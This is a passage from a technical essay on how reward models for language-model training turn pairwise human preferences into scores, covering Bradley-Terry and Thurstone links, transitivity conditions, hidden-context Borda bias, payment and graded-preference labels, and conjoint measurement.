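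If every prompt has the same link, we can also compare preference percentages between prompts. For example, a 73% preference on a medical prompt and a 73% preference on a spelling prompt represent equal score gaps. The scores then have a common unit, even if we don't know the link's shape. Equal score gaps may still differ in value.

The time people take to choose can help predict comparisons that nobody has made. *Time will tell* (2018) considers options x and y, each of which people have compared with z but not with the other. In a model based on score differences, these choices show which of x and y is better. If the model is right, adding response times makes it possible to predict exactly how often x would beat y.

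### Testing the formula

The Bradley-Terry model makes a prediction that other links don't share. For any three responses,

P(a,b) P(b,c) P(c,a) = P(b,a) P(c,b) P(a,c).

This is the product rule. To derive it, divide the left side by the right, which gives the odds of a over b, times the odds of b over c, times the odds of c over a. Under the model the logarithms of these odds are score differences, and they cancel around the loop:

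[r(a) − r(b)] + [r(b) − r(c)] + [r(c) − r(a)] = 0.

The product of the odds is therefore e⁰, or 1, and the two sides are equal.

The rule is also sufficient for the model to hold. If every three responses satisfy it and no probability is 0 or 1, we can choose any response e, set its score r(e) to 0, and set every other response's score to its log-odds against e. Applying the rule to a, b and e then shows that the log-odds of a over b are r(a) − r(b), as the model requires.

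Suppose raters choose a over b 75% of the time and b over c 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 in both comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model multiplies them, so it predicts odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for a over c. If raters choose a over c 85% of the time, the model is wrong about these three responses, though another link function may still fit them.

Inattention is enough to break the product rule. Suppose raters follow the model perfectly except that they choose at random in a tenth of comparisons. B then beats A 70.8% of the time, and C beats B 84.3% of the time. The product rule predicts that C beats A 92.9% of the time, but the true figure is 90.7%. The random choices leave the underlying scores unchanged and alter only the link, which now runs from 5% to 95% instead of from 0 to 100%.

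The quadruple condition still holds for these inattentive raters, because it applies to every model with a strictly increasing link between score differences and choice probabilities. It requires that

P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).

The left-hand inequality means that r(a) − r(b) ≥ r(c) − r(d). Adding r(b) − r(c) to both sides gives r(a) − r(c) ≥ r(b) − r(d), which is the right-hand inequality.

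Suppose four responses, a, b, c and d, lie on a line in that order, with a at the top. If a beats b 70% of the time and c beats d 60% of the time, the gap between a and b is wider than the gap between c and d. Adding the gap between b and c to both doesn't change which is wider, so a should beat c more often than b beats d. If a instead beats c 80% of the time and b beats d 85% of the time, no set of scores can explain the choices, whatever link function is used to turn wider gaps into higher win rates.

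Such raters could still seem sensible. Suppose b beats c 65% of the time and a beats d 90% of the time. All six percentages then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least ½, then P(a,c) is at least as large as either of them. The quadruple condition implies strong stochastic transitivity. A response has a probability of ½ against itself, so replacing d with c in the quadruple condition shows that P(a,b) ≥ ½ exactly when P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c). A similar substitution shows that P(b,c) ≥ ½ exactly when P(a,c) ≥ P(a,b).

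Ryan gives an example where strong transitivity holds but the quadruple condition fails because no response can win more than 75% of the time. Response a beats b 57.5% of the time, but both beat a weak response c 75% of the time. A score-difference model requires a to beat c more often than b does.

Strong transitivity alone supports little more than a ranking. Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that a slightly stricter version of it holds exactly when responses can be given scores such that the probability of choosing a over b rises with a's score and falls with b's (cited in Ryan, 2019, *Stochastic EU*). The theorem doesn't otherwise restrict how the two scores combine, so any increasing transformation of the scores would also work. One suitable score is how often a response beats some fixed opponent.

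Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a beats c at least half the time. If a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c 75% of the time, weak transitivity allows a to beat c at any rate from 50% up, strong transitivity requires at least 75%, and the Bradley-Terry model requires exactly 90%. Passing a transitivity test is therefore weak evidence that reward scores are spaced correctly.

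According to Ryan, Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition doesn't guarantee scores by itself, which is why Debreu also needed solvability. For a small set of responses, checking the whole list of inequalities is a more complete test.

### How much the choice of link matters

The main alternative to the logistic link is the normal link, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. It sets P(A over B) to Φ(r(A) − r(B)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-Francois Ton derive both links by assuming that each rater judges a response by its true score plus a personal deviation, then picks the response with the higher total. This gives Thurstone's link if the deviations are normally distributed, and the logistic link if they follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve.

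The logistic and normal links are very hard to tell apart in the middle of the range. If a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, the logistic link predicts that a beats c 88% of the time and the normal link predicts 89%. Detecting a difference that small would take about 4,000 comparisons of a with c, even if we knew the other two percentages exactly. Brogden (1977) calls the logistic curve "substantially equivalent" to the normal one in *The rasch model, the law of comparative judgment and additive conjoint measurement*. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reports that the fitted models are usually very similar.

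The predictions diverge when preferences are strong. If a beats b 95% of the time and b beats c 95% of the time, the logistic link predicts that a loses to c about once in 360 comparisons, and the normal link predicts about once in 2,000. A thousand comparisons of a with c would therefore produce about three losses on average under the logistic link and fewer than one under the normal link. Few developers would pay raters to compare a pair that many times when the answer is so obvious.

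The table shows the score gap that corresponds to each win rate under each link. Both columns are scaled so that a 73% win rate gives a gap of 1, which makes them comparable.

| How often the better response wins | Gap under the logistic link | Gap under the normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.21 | 2.09 |
| 95% | 2.96 | 2.68 |
| 99% | 4.62 | 3.80 |
| 99.9% | 6.94 | 5.04 |

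The columns nearly agree up to 90%, but going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 units under the logistic link and 1.2 under the normal link. Penalised training magnifies this difference because it turns score gaps into ratios of probabilities. With β at 1 on the logistic scale and the two links matched at 73%, a 99.9% preference multiplies the relative probability of the winning response by about 1,000 under the logistic link and about 150 under the normal link. A developer could therefore see no meaningful difference in accuracy between the two models on the same data, yet end up with a noticeably different policy depending on which one they used.

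### When each pair is compared once

Bradley-Terry scores are much easier to estimate in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from different language models. Sun, Shen and Ton cite 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. Reward modelling typically has N responses and only N/2 comparisons, with each response appearing once. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs requires the number of comparisons to grow at least as fast as N log N.

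Without further assumptions, a dataset like this provides almost no information about the gaps between scores, because no response appears in more than one pair and one response in each pair has won all its comparisons.

The reward model avoids this problem by calculating scores from features of the text. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. Suppose there are 100 pairs on different prompts, the two responses in each pair differ only in that one cites a source, and raters choose that response 73 times. The fitted weight for a citation is then about 1 point. The model doesn't need repeated comparisons of the same two responses because it treats the 100 pairs as repetitions of one another.

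A neural network does something similar with features that it learns, so the gaps depend on which pairs it groups together. If a larger network learns some detail that separates the 73 wins from the 27 losses, it can predict every choice correctly, and the gap it assigns no longer has to be 1. The training loss falls whether the detail is real, and the network has learned something about raters, or is a coincidence, and the network has memorised noise.

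Once a network predicts every choice in its data, widening the gaps between scores, for example by doubling every score, always lowers the loss. The loss on one comparison is −log σ(gap), which is 0.049 at a gap of 3, 0.0025 at a gap of 6 and about 0.000006 at a gap of 12, and it never reaches zero. The size of the scores therefore depends on when the developer stops training and on any regularisation, meaning a penalty on large weights or large scores.

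Suppose A beat B in a single comparison, and the developer adds a penalty of λ times the squared gap to the loss. With λ at 0.01, the gap that minimises the loss is about 2.8, which implies that A would win 94% of repeated comparisons. With λ at 0.001, the gap is about 4.7, which implies 99%. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the developer's choice of λ. Developers usually choose such settings by accuracy on held-out comparisons, which depends only on the sign of each gap. Held-out loss is a better guide because it penalises overconfident predictions, though it checks the gaps only on average.

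Collecting more choices doesn't help when a preference is unanimous. Davidson and Marschak point out that people will always choose 6 cents over 5 cents and 500 dollars over nothing. If equal probabilities meant equal gaps, an extra cent would be worth as much as 500 dollars. Their theory therefore excludes certain choices, meaning those made with probability 1. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) gives a more general form of the model that allows them. Options fall into tiers, an option in a higher tier always beats one in a lower tier, and the ratio formula applies only within a tier. Log-odds then measure the gaps within each tier, but the tiers themselves are only ordered. A reward model still gives every option a score on a single scale, so its gaps between tiers come from the training procedure.

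### Conditions for recovering the true scores

Sun, Shen and Ton study when a network trained on sparse comparisons still learns the right scores. They assume that every response has a true score, which varies smoothly with an embedding, a fixed list of numbers describing the prompt and response. They also assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and seldom face pairs so unequal that the choice is nearly certain. The network's size must suit the amount of data, and training must come close to the lowest possible loss. They prove that, under these conditions, the predicted choice probabilities converge on the true ones as comparisons accumulate. Score differences also converge on their true values over most of the embedding space.

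The theorem shows that sparse comparisons are no obstacle in principle. It is less reassuring about any particular reward model, because it assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula is accurate, which is in doubt. The bound on the error in a score gap contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is close to the choice probability. This factor is 4 for an even choice, about 100 at 99% and about 1,000 at 99.9%, so gaps are least reliable when one response is almost always preferred.

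The guaranteed rate of convergence can also be extremely slow. Its main term is the number of comparisons raised to a small negative power, which gets closer to zero as the embedding gets longer. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers and moderately smooth scores, ten times as many comparisons would reduce that term by less than 1%. Real networks may do much better than this worst case if only a few directions in the embedding matter to raters.

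The paper describes the recovered scores as correct up to an added constant. If raters only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant, and how scores line up across prompts depends on how the network generalises. Sun, Shen and Ton propose also comparing responses to different prompts, which would fix these constants relative to one another. In their simulations this produced better reward models, especially when two responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. However, the simulated raters' judgements came from a reward model that already scored every prompt on one scale, which a person doesn't have when asked whether one user's poem is better than another user's tax advice.

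### Whether a correct ranking is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton use a theorem and a set of experiments to argue that a correct ranking, which they call order consistency, is enough.

The theorem assumes only that raters' accuracy increases with the true gap between two responses, which holds for both the logistic and normal links. Under this assumption, a model that agrees closely enough with the raters also agrees with the true order most of the time. The guarantee requires more than 85% agreement with the raters. In the default setting of the paper's experiments, simulated raters make mistakes in about 28% to 30% of comparisons, so even a perfect model would agree with them only 70% to 72% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the experimental results.

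One alternative to the Bradley-Terry model is to train an ordinary classifier on individual responses, labeling the chosen response in each comparison a winner and the other a loser. The classifier learns to predict these labels, and its predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward score. This lets developers use standard tools such as decision trees, which don't easily fit the paired structure of Bradley-Terry training.

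The experiments covered more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two prompt datasets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For each test prompt, the language model wrote 500 responses, the trained reward model picked one, and the reward model that had simulated the raters scored the pick. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and their performance fell less as rater errors increased.

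The simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and only their level of noise changed between runs. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from how the methods learn from limited, noisy data, not from the formula being false. The advantage might be different with human raters.

Picking the best of 500 responses requires only a ranking, so the experiments support the argument for that use. Sun, Shen and Ton tested selection partly because reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation to repeat thousands of times. They didn't test whether classifier scores work as well when training maximises average reward minus a penalty, an objective that depends on the spacing between scores.

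They could do worse, because a classifier estimates how often a response beats the opponents it happens to meet, and this can distort gaps severely even when the Bradley-Terry model is true. Suppose four responses have true scores of 0, 3, 7 and 10, and half of their opponents score 0 and half score 10. The log-odds of winning are then about −1.10, −0.09, 0.09 and 1.10. The order is correct, but the gap between the middle two has shrunk from 4 points to less than 0.2, because both nearly always beat the weak opponents and lose to the strong ones.

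Suppose one policy always gives a response with a true score of 7, while another gives a response with a true score of 10 in 60% of cases and one with a true score of 0 in the rest. The first policy is better by average true score, at 7 against 6, but the second is better by average classifier score, at 0.22 against 0.09.

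## Whether choice frequency measures how much better a response is

With enough comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model can recover how often raters choose one response over another. Reward training then treats that frequency as a measure of how much better the chosen response is. This step relies on a two-premise argument that is much older than language models.

One premise is that raters make errors in judging value, and choose the worse response more often when two responses are close in value. The other, the equal-noise premise, is that these errors in judgment have the same distribution for every pair of responses and every prompt. If both premises are true, two pairs with the same choice probability have the same difference in value. If the errors also follow a logistic distribution, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in value, in a unit that depends on the size of the errors.

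Gustav Fechner used similar reasoning in 1860 to measure sensation. People find it hard to put a number on how much louder one tone seems than another, but an experimenter can count how often they notice the difference. Fechner treated every just noticeable difference as an equal step of sensation, so he could measure a large difference by counting the steps. In the 1920s Thurstone extended the idea to things with no physical measure, such as the seriousness of crimes. The random deviations behind Thurstone's normal link represent changes in the impression an item makes from one occasion to the next.

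Thurstone's general formula does without the equal-noise premise:

P(A over B) = Φ((v(A) − v(B)) / s(A,B)).

Here v is value, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and s(A,B) is the standard deviation of the error in comparing A with B. We can therefore infer only the ratio of the difference in value to the size of the error from a choice probability. The normal link uses the same s for every pair, which makes this ratio proportional to the difference in value. The Bradley-Terry model makes the same simplification with a logistic curve.

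### Two near-certain choices

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* contains a thought experiment that casts doubt on the equal-noise premise. In one pair, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In another pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Nearly every rater would choose the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign both pairs about the same score gap.

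This can happen because, in Thurstone's formula, choice frequency depends on the difference in value between two responses divided by the standard deviation of the error in comparing them. When two responses differ by only one word, almost everything else that could sway a rater is the same in both, so the errors in judging them mostly cancel out. Suppose correcting the typo is worth 0.1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.04, while correcting the medical advice is worth 10 and the error has a standard deviation of 4. Both ratios are 2.5, so raters choose the corrected response 99.4% of the time in each case. The log-odds are therefore about 5.1 for both corrections, although one is worth a hundred times as much as the other.

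The problem can get worse when a choice is less certain, although one could argue that near-certain choices are a special case, since Davidson and Marschak excluded certain choices from their theory. Suppose the medical error is subtle and raters choose the accurate response only 65% of the time, while 99% still choose the response without the typo. The score gap is then 0.6 for the medical correction and 4.6 for the typo, because frequency in this case mainly measures how easy a difference is to see.

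### How noise compresses a prompt's scores

The equal-noise premise can also fail between prompts, even if it holds within each one. Suppose two prompts each have three responses worth 0, 1 and 3, and raters' errors are three times as large on the second prompt, perhaps because its responses are long and technical. The choice probability is then σ(difference in value) on the first prompt, as before, and σ(difference in value / 3) on the second.

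| Comparison | Difference in value | Choice rate on the first prompt | Score gap on the first prompt | Choice rate on the second prompt | Score gap on the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 73% | 1 | 58% | 0.33 |
| C over B | 2 | 88% | 2 | 66% | 0.67 |
| C over A | 3 | 95% | 3 | 73% | 1 |

The scores on the second prompt are 0, 0.33 and 1, a third of what they should be. If the reference policy gives the three responses equally often and β is 1, training reduces the worst response to 4% of answers on the first prompt but only to 20% on the second.

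The reward scores also lead to wrong trade-offs between prompts. Suppose one available policy improves the second prompt's response from A to C, an improvement worth 3, and another improves the first prompt's response from B to C, an improvement worth 2. The reward scores rise by 1 and 2 respectively, so training favors the policy with the less valuable improvement.

More comparisons on the two prompts would not reveal the mistake, because the Bradley-Terry model fits each prompt exactly. The product rule and the quadruple condition both hold, and the scores on each prompt form an interval scale, but the two scales lack a common unit. Noise that varies from pair to pair on a single prompt is easier to detect, because it can violate those conditions.

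Uncertainty about which response is better is different from a small difference in value. Some compression may be welcome as caution on prompts where raters often err, because developers have less reason to trust the scores there. But in the example, unlimited comparisons have settled the order on both prompts, so no uncertainty remains. The responses that people find hardest to judge may also include some of the most important ones.

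### When frequency measures agreement

Reward training pools the choices of many raters, so a choice rate of 73% may mean that 73% of people would always choose one response and 27% would always choose the other. In that case, the rate measures how many people agree on which response is better.

Agreement among raters can be high even when each has only a slight preference. Suppose how much better raters consider one response than another is normally distributed with a mean of 1. If the standard deviation is 2, 69% of raters choose the better response. If it is 0.5, 98% do, even though the average strength of preference is the same.

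In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study Bradley-Terry training on choices pooled across "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or a passing lapse of attention. They prove that this training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that raters prefer a response to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model that can give any response any score.

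The Borda count comes from a voting rule, and an example shows how it differs from average value. Suppose 60% of raters value three responses at 10, 1 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1. Given any two responses, each rater always picks the one they value more.

| Response | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
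| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

A has by far the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the reward model scores B highest because B beats C every time, while A wins only 60% of its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank responses in the wrong order even when the majority prefers the better response in every pair.

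The scores also depend on which responses are in the pool. If the developer removes C, A scores higher than B. Raising A's value to the first group from 10 to 1,000 would not change the scores, since those raters already choose A every time. A rater's influence on a response's Borda count depends only on how many other responses that rater places below it.

Raters who understand this could exploit it. If the 60% group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A would rank first.

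Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices removes this information, which a minority badly needs. Maximising average value would favour keeping it, but catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences can also be dangerous.

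They found a similar effect in real data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of one safe response and one response to a successful jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the jailbroken response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for one trained on both.

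To address this, the researchers estimate a distribution of values for each response instead of a single score. One version gives each response a mean and a variance and uses Thurstone's general formula with independent errors, which relaxes the equal-noise premise. Another places probabilities on a grid of values. When the researchers judged responses by the low end of the grid version's distributions, the rate of preferring jailbroken responses fell to 13.4%. Accuracy on the helpfulness data was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on both kinds of data. But another of their theorems shows that no method can recover average value in every case, because even unlimited pooled comparisons sometimes leave the order of the averages undetermined.

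Aouad and colleagues describe the bias as unequal weighting of raters. In their model with text features, if the differences in features between responses follow a normal distribution, standard training recovers the direction of a weighted average of the raters' preferences. Each rater's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the rater's probability of choosing a given response. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice but about 0.01 for a 99% choice, raters with strong preferences get less weight.

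In Aouad and colleagues' formula, a rater's weight shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences as those preferences get stronger, so the rater's total influence on the average levels off. Their conclusion that the strongest raters drop out of the average altogether is stronger than the formula implies. If a typical difference in utility is 1 for one rater and 10 for another, the second has only about twice as much influence. Raising the 10 to 20 increases the second rater's influence by about 1%.

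Their sign estimator trains the model to minimise the number of choices it predicts wrongly, instead of the usual logarithmic loss. It therefore fits the majority's choice on each kind of pair and ignores the size of the majority. This improves the ranking, but gives up inferring how much better a response is from how often it is chosen. In a simulation where the raters were 200 personas that GPT-4o-mini played from people's survey answers, the angle between the estimated feature weights and the true average weights fell from 63 to 41 degrees, which is still a large error.

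### Asking what an improvement is worth

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure strength of preference directly. They asked five labelers for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. The labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. Whitfill and Slocum reported that stating an amount took about 6 to 10% longer than only choosing a response.

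The researchers divided each labeler's payments by their standard deviation to put them on a similar scale. They then trained a model so that the gap between two scores matched the stated payment w, by minimising

(r(better response) − r(worse response) − w)².

Some of the payments look sensible. After this rescaling, one labeler put a high value of 6.34 on replacing the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a full answer about data structures. A labeler valued the difference between two accurate descriptions of the nuclear family at 0.13.

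The payments have several weaknesses as a measure. They were hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found stated and actual payments to be fairly similar. Some labelers gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of dollar amounts, and the dataset mixes the two. Only one labeler judged each training pair, and labelers agreed with one another about 67% of the time on a separate set.

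Dividing by each labeler's standard deviation corrects for labelers who use larger numbers for the same improvements, but it also shrinks the payments of a labeler who happened to judge more important prompts. This removes the common unit that the payments were meant to supply. Randomly assigning prompts to labelers would reduce this risk.

Payments also measure value only if value is linear in money, meaning that an improvement worth $5 to someone is five times as good as one worth $1. Whitfill and Slocum assume this throughout. It's plausible for small sums and a single person, since spending a few dollars hardly changes what the next dollar is worth. Comparing payments from different people also requires a dollar to be worth the same to each of them, but it's worth less to a rich labeler than to a poor one.

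#### How well the payments predict preferences

Whitfill and Slocum compared training on payments with DPO, which used only which response was chosen in each pair. The payment-trained model's score gaps predicted payments on held-out pairs with 55.92% lower squared error than DPO's. They take this as evidence that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to ordinal data misses much of the strength of preference.

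However, this comparison favours the model that trained on the target measure. Squared error also penalises a difference in units. If DPO's gaps were exactly twice the payments on every pair, they would capture relative strength perfectly, yet their squared error would be the same as if the model had predicted zero for every pair. The researchers matched the overall spread of the payments to that of Bradley-Terry values for training, which reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. A fairer test would rescale each model's gaps to fit the payments as well as possible, or check only whether pairs with larger gaps have larger payments.

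They also argue that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong because the payments cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would, and have thinner tails. But the model's logistic curve describes the errors in repeated choices between the same two responses, not how differences in value vary from pair to pair. If every pair in a dataset had a true difference of 1, the distribution of differences would be a single spike, and the Bradley-Terry model could still be exactly right.

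Their best evidence comes from an experiment that used labelers' preferences between whole models as the standard. Labelers saw two models that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better response to each prompt, stated a payment, and then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on payments selected the preferred model 90.27% of the time and training on choices selected it 83.29% of the time. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on payments was correct 44 times and training on choices was correct 16 times. These counts add up to more than 48 because either selection counted as correct when a labeler was indifferent.

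This shows that the payments contain useful information about trade-offs between prompts. It is weaker evidence against choice frequencies, because each prompt had only one choice, so DPO had no frequencies to use. The same labelers supplied the payments and the overall preferences, so some may have chosen between the models by adding up the amounts they had just written. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which may exaggerate the difference.

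Their full-scale training results are more modest. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real payments and compared it with one trained on the choices alone.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
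| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

One would expect this pattern if payments shifted training towards important differences at the expense of style. But the improvements are small, and the paper gives no margins of error. The results also depend heavily on β. In the first row, the two figures become 50% and 65% with a smaller β, and both become 34% with a larger one.

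#### A consistency check for payments

If payments measure differences on an interval scale, they should add up. A person who would pay $1 to move from A to B and $2 to move from B to C should pay $3 to move from A to C. Suppose instead that people report the square root of what each improvement is worth to them. They would report $1, $1.41 and $1.73, and the first two add up to $2.41 rather than $1.73.

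Researchers could run this check by collecting payments for all three pairs among three responses to one prompt. They would need to separate the questions so that labelers couldn't add their earlier answers. They would also need to record a payment as negative when a labeler reverses the expected order, because otherwise random errors would inflate the payments for small differences. With enough sets of three, the remaining errors should average out.

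The check doesn't depend on the unit, because doubling all of a labeler's payments would double both sides. For the same reason, it can't show that two labelers use the same unit or that a dollar represents the same value on every prompt. Training a reward model can't replace the check, because the gaps between the model's scores add up even if the payments don't.

If payments passed the test for an interval scale, researchers could use them to test whether choice frequency measures how much better a response is. They would collect many choices for each pair that has a payment and check whether pairs with equal choice rates also have equal payments. Researchers can't run this check on Whitfill and Slocum's training data because it contains only one judgement per pair.

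### Grades and comparisons between preferences

Raters can grade the strength of a preference more easily than they can put an amount of money on it. Meta used such grades for Llama 2 in 2023. Its developers reported that reward scores rose with raters' judgements of quality on a seven-point scale, which supports the order of the scores but not their spacing. They also tried adding margins to the training loss that required larger score gaps for stronger preferences. They chose equally spaced margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for responses rated significantly better, better, slightly better and negligibly better.

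Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn the steps from the data using ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. The method adds a random logistic error to the score gap, and thresholds determine which grade the total falls into. Suppose the grades "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" start at 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A score gap of 1 then gives about a 25% chance of "slightly better", 26% of "better" and 12% of "significantly better". In the remaining cases, the rater sees no difference or prefers the other response.

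The researchers trained on datasets with seven grades, from −3 to 3. Their best method predicted the exact grade for 30% of 448 test pairs and came within one grade for 72.5%, compared with about 85% on validation data. When they fitted thresholds to models already trained with hand-set margins or weights, those models came within one grade less than half the time. A model can therefore choose the right response fairly often while capturing little about how strongly raters prefer it. The 72.5% is hard to interpret without a simple baseline, since always predicting a tie would come within one grade whenever the true grade was −1, 0 or 1.

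With learned thresholds, the method doesn't have to assume that grades are equally spaced, but it still assumes that the error distribution and thresholds are the same for every rater and prompt. If raters err more on technical prompts, or if one rater calls an improvement "significant" and another calls it "slight", the score gaps will still be distorted.

The unit also remains partly arbitrary. As in Bradley-Terry training, a model that fits all its data can keep lowering the loss by widening its score gaps, so Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on large thresholds. When their model ranked a pair wrongly, its average score gap was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. They call this an 87% reduction in the severity of errors, but some of it may come from the penalty changing the unit. The number of errors also fell, from 433 to 282, and that comparison doesn't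 depend on the unit.

Another option is to ask which of two preferences is stronger. A rater who prefers A to B and C to D might judge that the improvement from B to A is larger than the improvement from D to C. This gives

r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D).

The two pairs can come from different prompts, so the answers can help establish a common unit. They give only the order of the gaps, but with enough responses, that order can determine an interval scale, as it did when we knew only that the link function was increasing. Here, though, raters compare the strengths themselves, so we don't have to infer them from how often raters err.

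Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, built a version of DPO that trains on such judgements. It uses the score gap for the weaker preference as the margin that the stronger preference should exceed. They tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had rated each response, and used those ratings to infer which preference was stronger.

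Ordinary DPO's score gaps had a linear correlation of only 0.29 with the rating gaps, so they accounted for less than 9% of the variation in the rating gaps. Training on comparisons between randomly paired preferences raised the correlation to 0.36, slightly above the 0.34 from training with the actual rating gaps as margins. Another way of choosing the comparisons raised the rank correlation from ordinary DPO's 0.30 to 0.37, so the model ordered the gaps better. But it lowered the linear correlation to 0.24, which suggests that the spacing of the gaps got worse.

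In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger. The correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.14, and a separate reward model scored the trained model's responses above those of ordinary DPO 62% of the time. Neither experiment used human judgements of strength. Chittepu and colleagues argue that people should find it easier to compare the strength of preferences than to give numerical ratings, which is plausible for two short answers. It's less clear that someone could judge whether the difference in quality between two poems is larger than the difference between two tax explanations.

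### What choices reveal about strength

Despite these problems, a higher choice rate does mean a larger difference in value if the equal-noise premise holds. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this for pooled raters. If the departures from average value are independent and have the same distribution for every response, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average value. The distribution can have almost any ordinary shape. The theorem guarantees only the correct order, and recovering the spacing also requires the right link function.

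Choice frequency most plausibly measures how much better a response is when the comparisons are similarly difficult, such as when raters with similar expertise compare answers to one kind of factual question. Choice rates of 60% and 80% on such pairs probably reflect weaker and stronger preferences. This is least plausible when one pair differs by a typo and another by a medical judgement, or when raters agree about one topic and are divided over another.

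*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) examines how much reward models learn about preference strength without a direct measure of it. It introduces the Pearson distance correlation, which compares the sizes of the true and predicted differences in value across many pairs. The correlation is 1 if the predicted sizes rise linearly with the true ones and 0 if the model has learned nothing about them. For true values of 0, 1 and 3, the square-root scores 0, 1 and 1.73 give the right order but a distance correlation of only about 0.71. Dividing the true values by 3 gives the compressed scores 0, 0.33 and 1, which would still have a correlation of 1, so the measure can't detect a change of unit on a single prompt. If it pooled pairs from several prompts, it could detect that some prompts' scores were more compressed than others.

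In the simulations, ordinary Bradley-Terry models consistently had a distance correlation above zero, even when the simulated raters made no errors and there was therefore no information about the gaps in the choice rates. The network must have learned about distances some other way, probably by having to fit many comparisons with one smooth function. Real reward models may benefit in the same way, but the simulated items had far simpler features than text, and the noisy simulations applied the same level of choice noise to every pair.

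The ResponseRank method adds a separate signal of preference strength, such as how quickly a rater chose. It sorts comparisons by that signal within groups where the signal should mean the same thing, such as one rater's choices, and trains the reward model so that its score gaps follow that order. In the simulations, it needed 61 to 83% as much data to match the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tried three signals on MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgements of each pair. Response times did poorly, perhaps because raters also had to grade and justify their choices. Using raters' statements of whether a preference was clear or slight raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points. Using agreement among the four raters raised it by 3 points.

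Agreement is a rough choice frequency, so frequency was the most useful of the three signals. But the test measured how often the model ranked responses correctly, and a distance correlation can't be calculated on real data because the true values aren't known. The improvement may mean that agreement tracks strength of preference, or only that pairs on which all four raters agree have more reliable labels.

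## Additive conjoint measurement and its cancellation conditions

Choice frequencies, payments and grades give an interval scale only with an extra assumption about raters' errors, the value of money or the spacing of categories, respectively. Additive conjoint measurement uses only the order of responses. It applies when responses vary on two or more factors, such as factual accuracy and clarity, and builds the scale from how raters trade one factor against another. The order must meet certain conditions for such a scale to exist, so data can refute the claim that it does.

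### Measuring without laying things end to end

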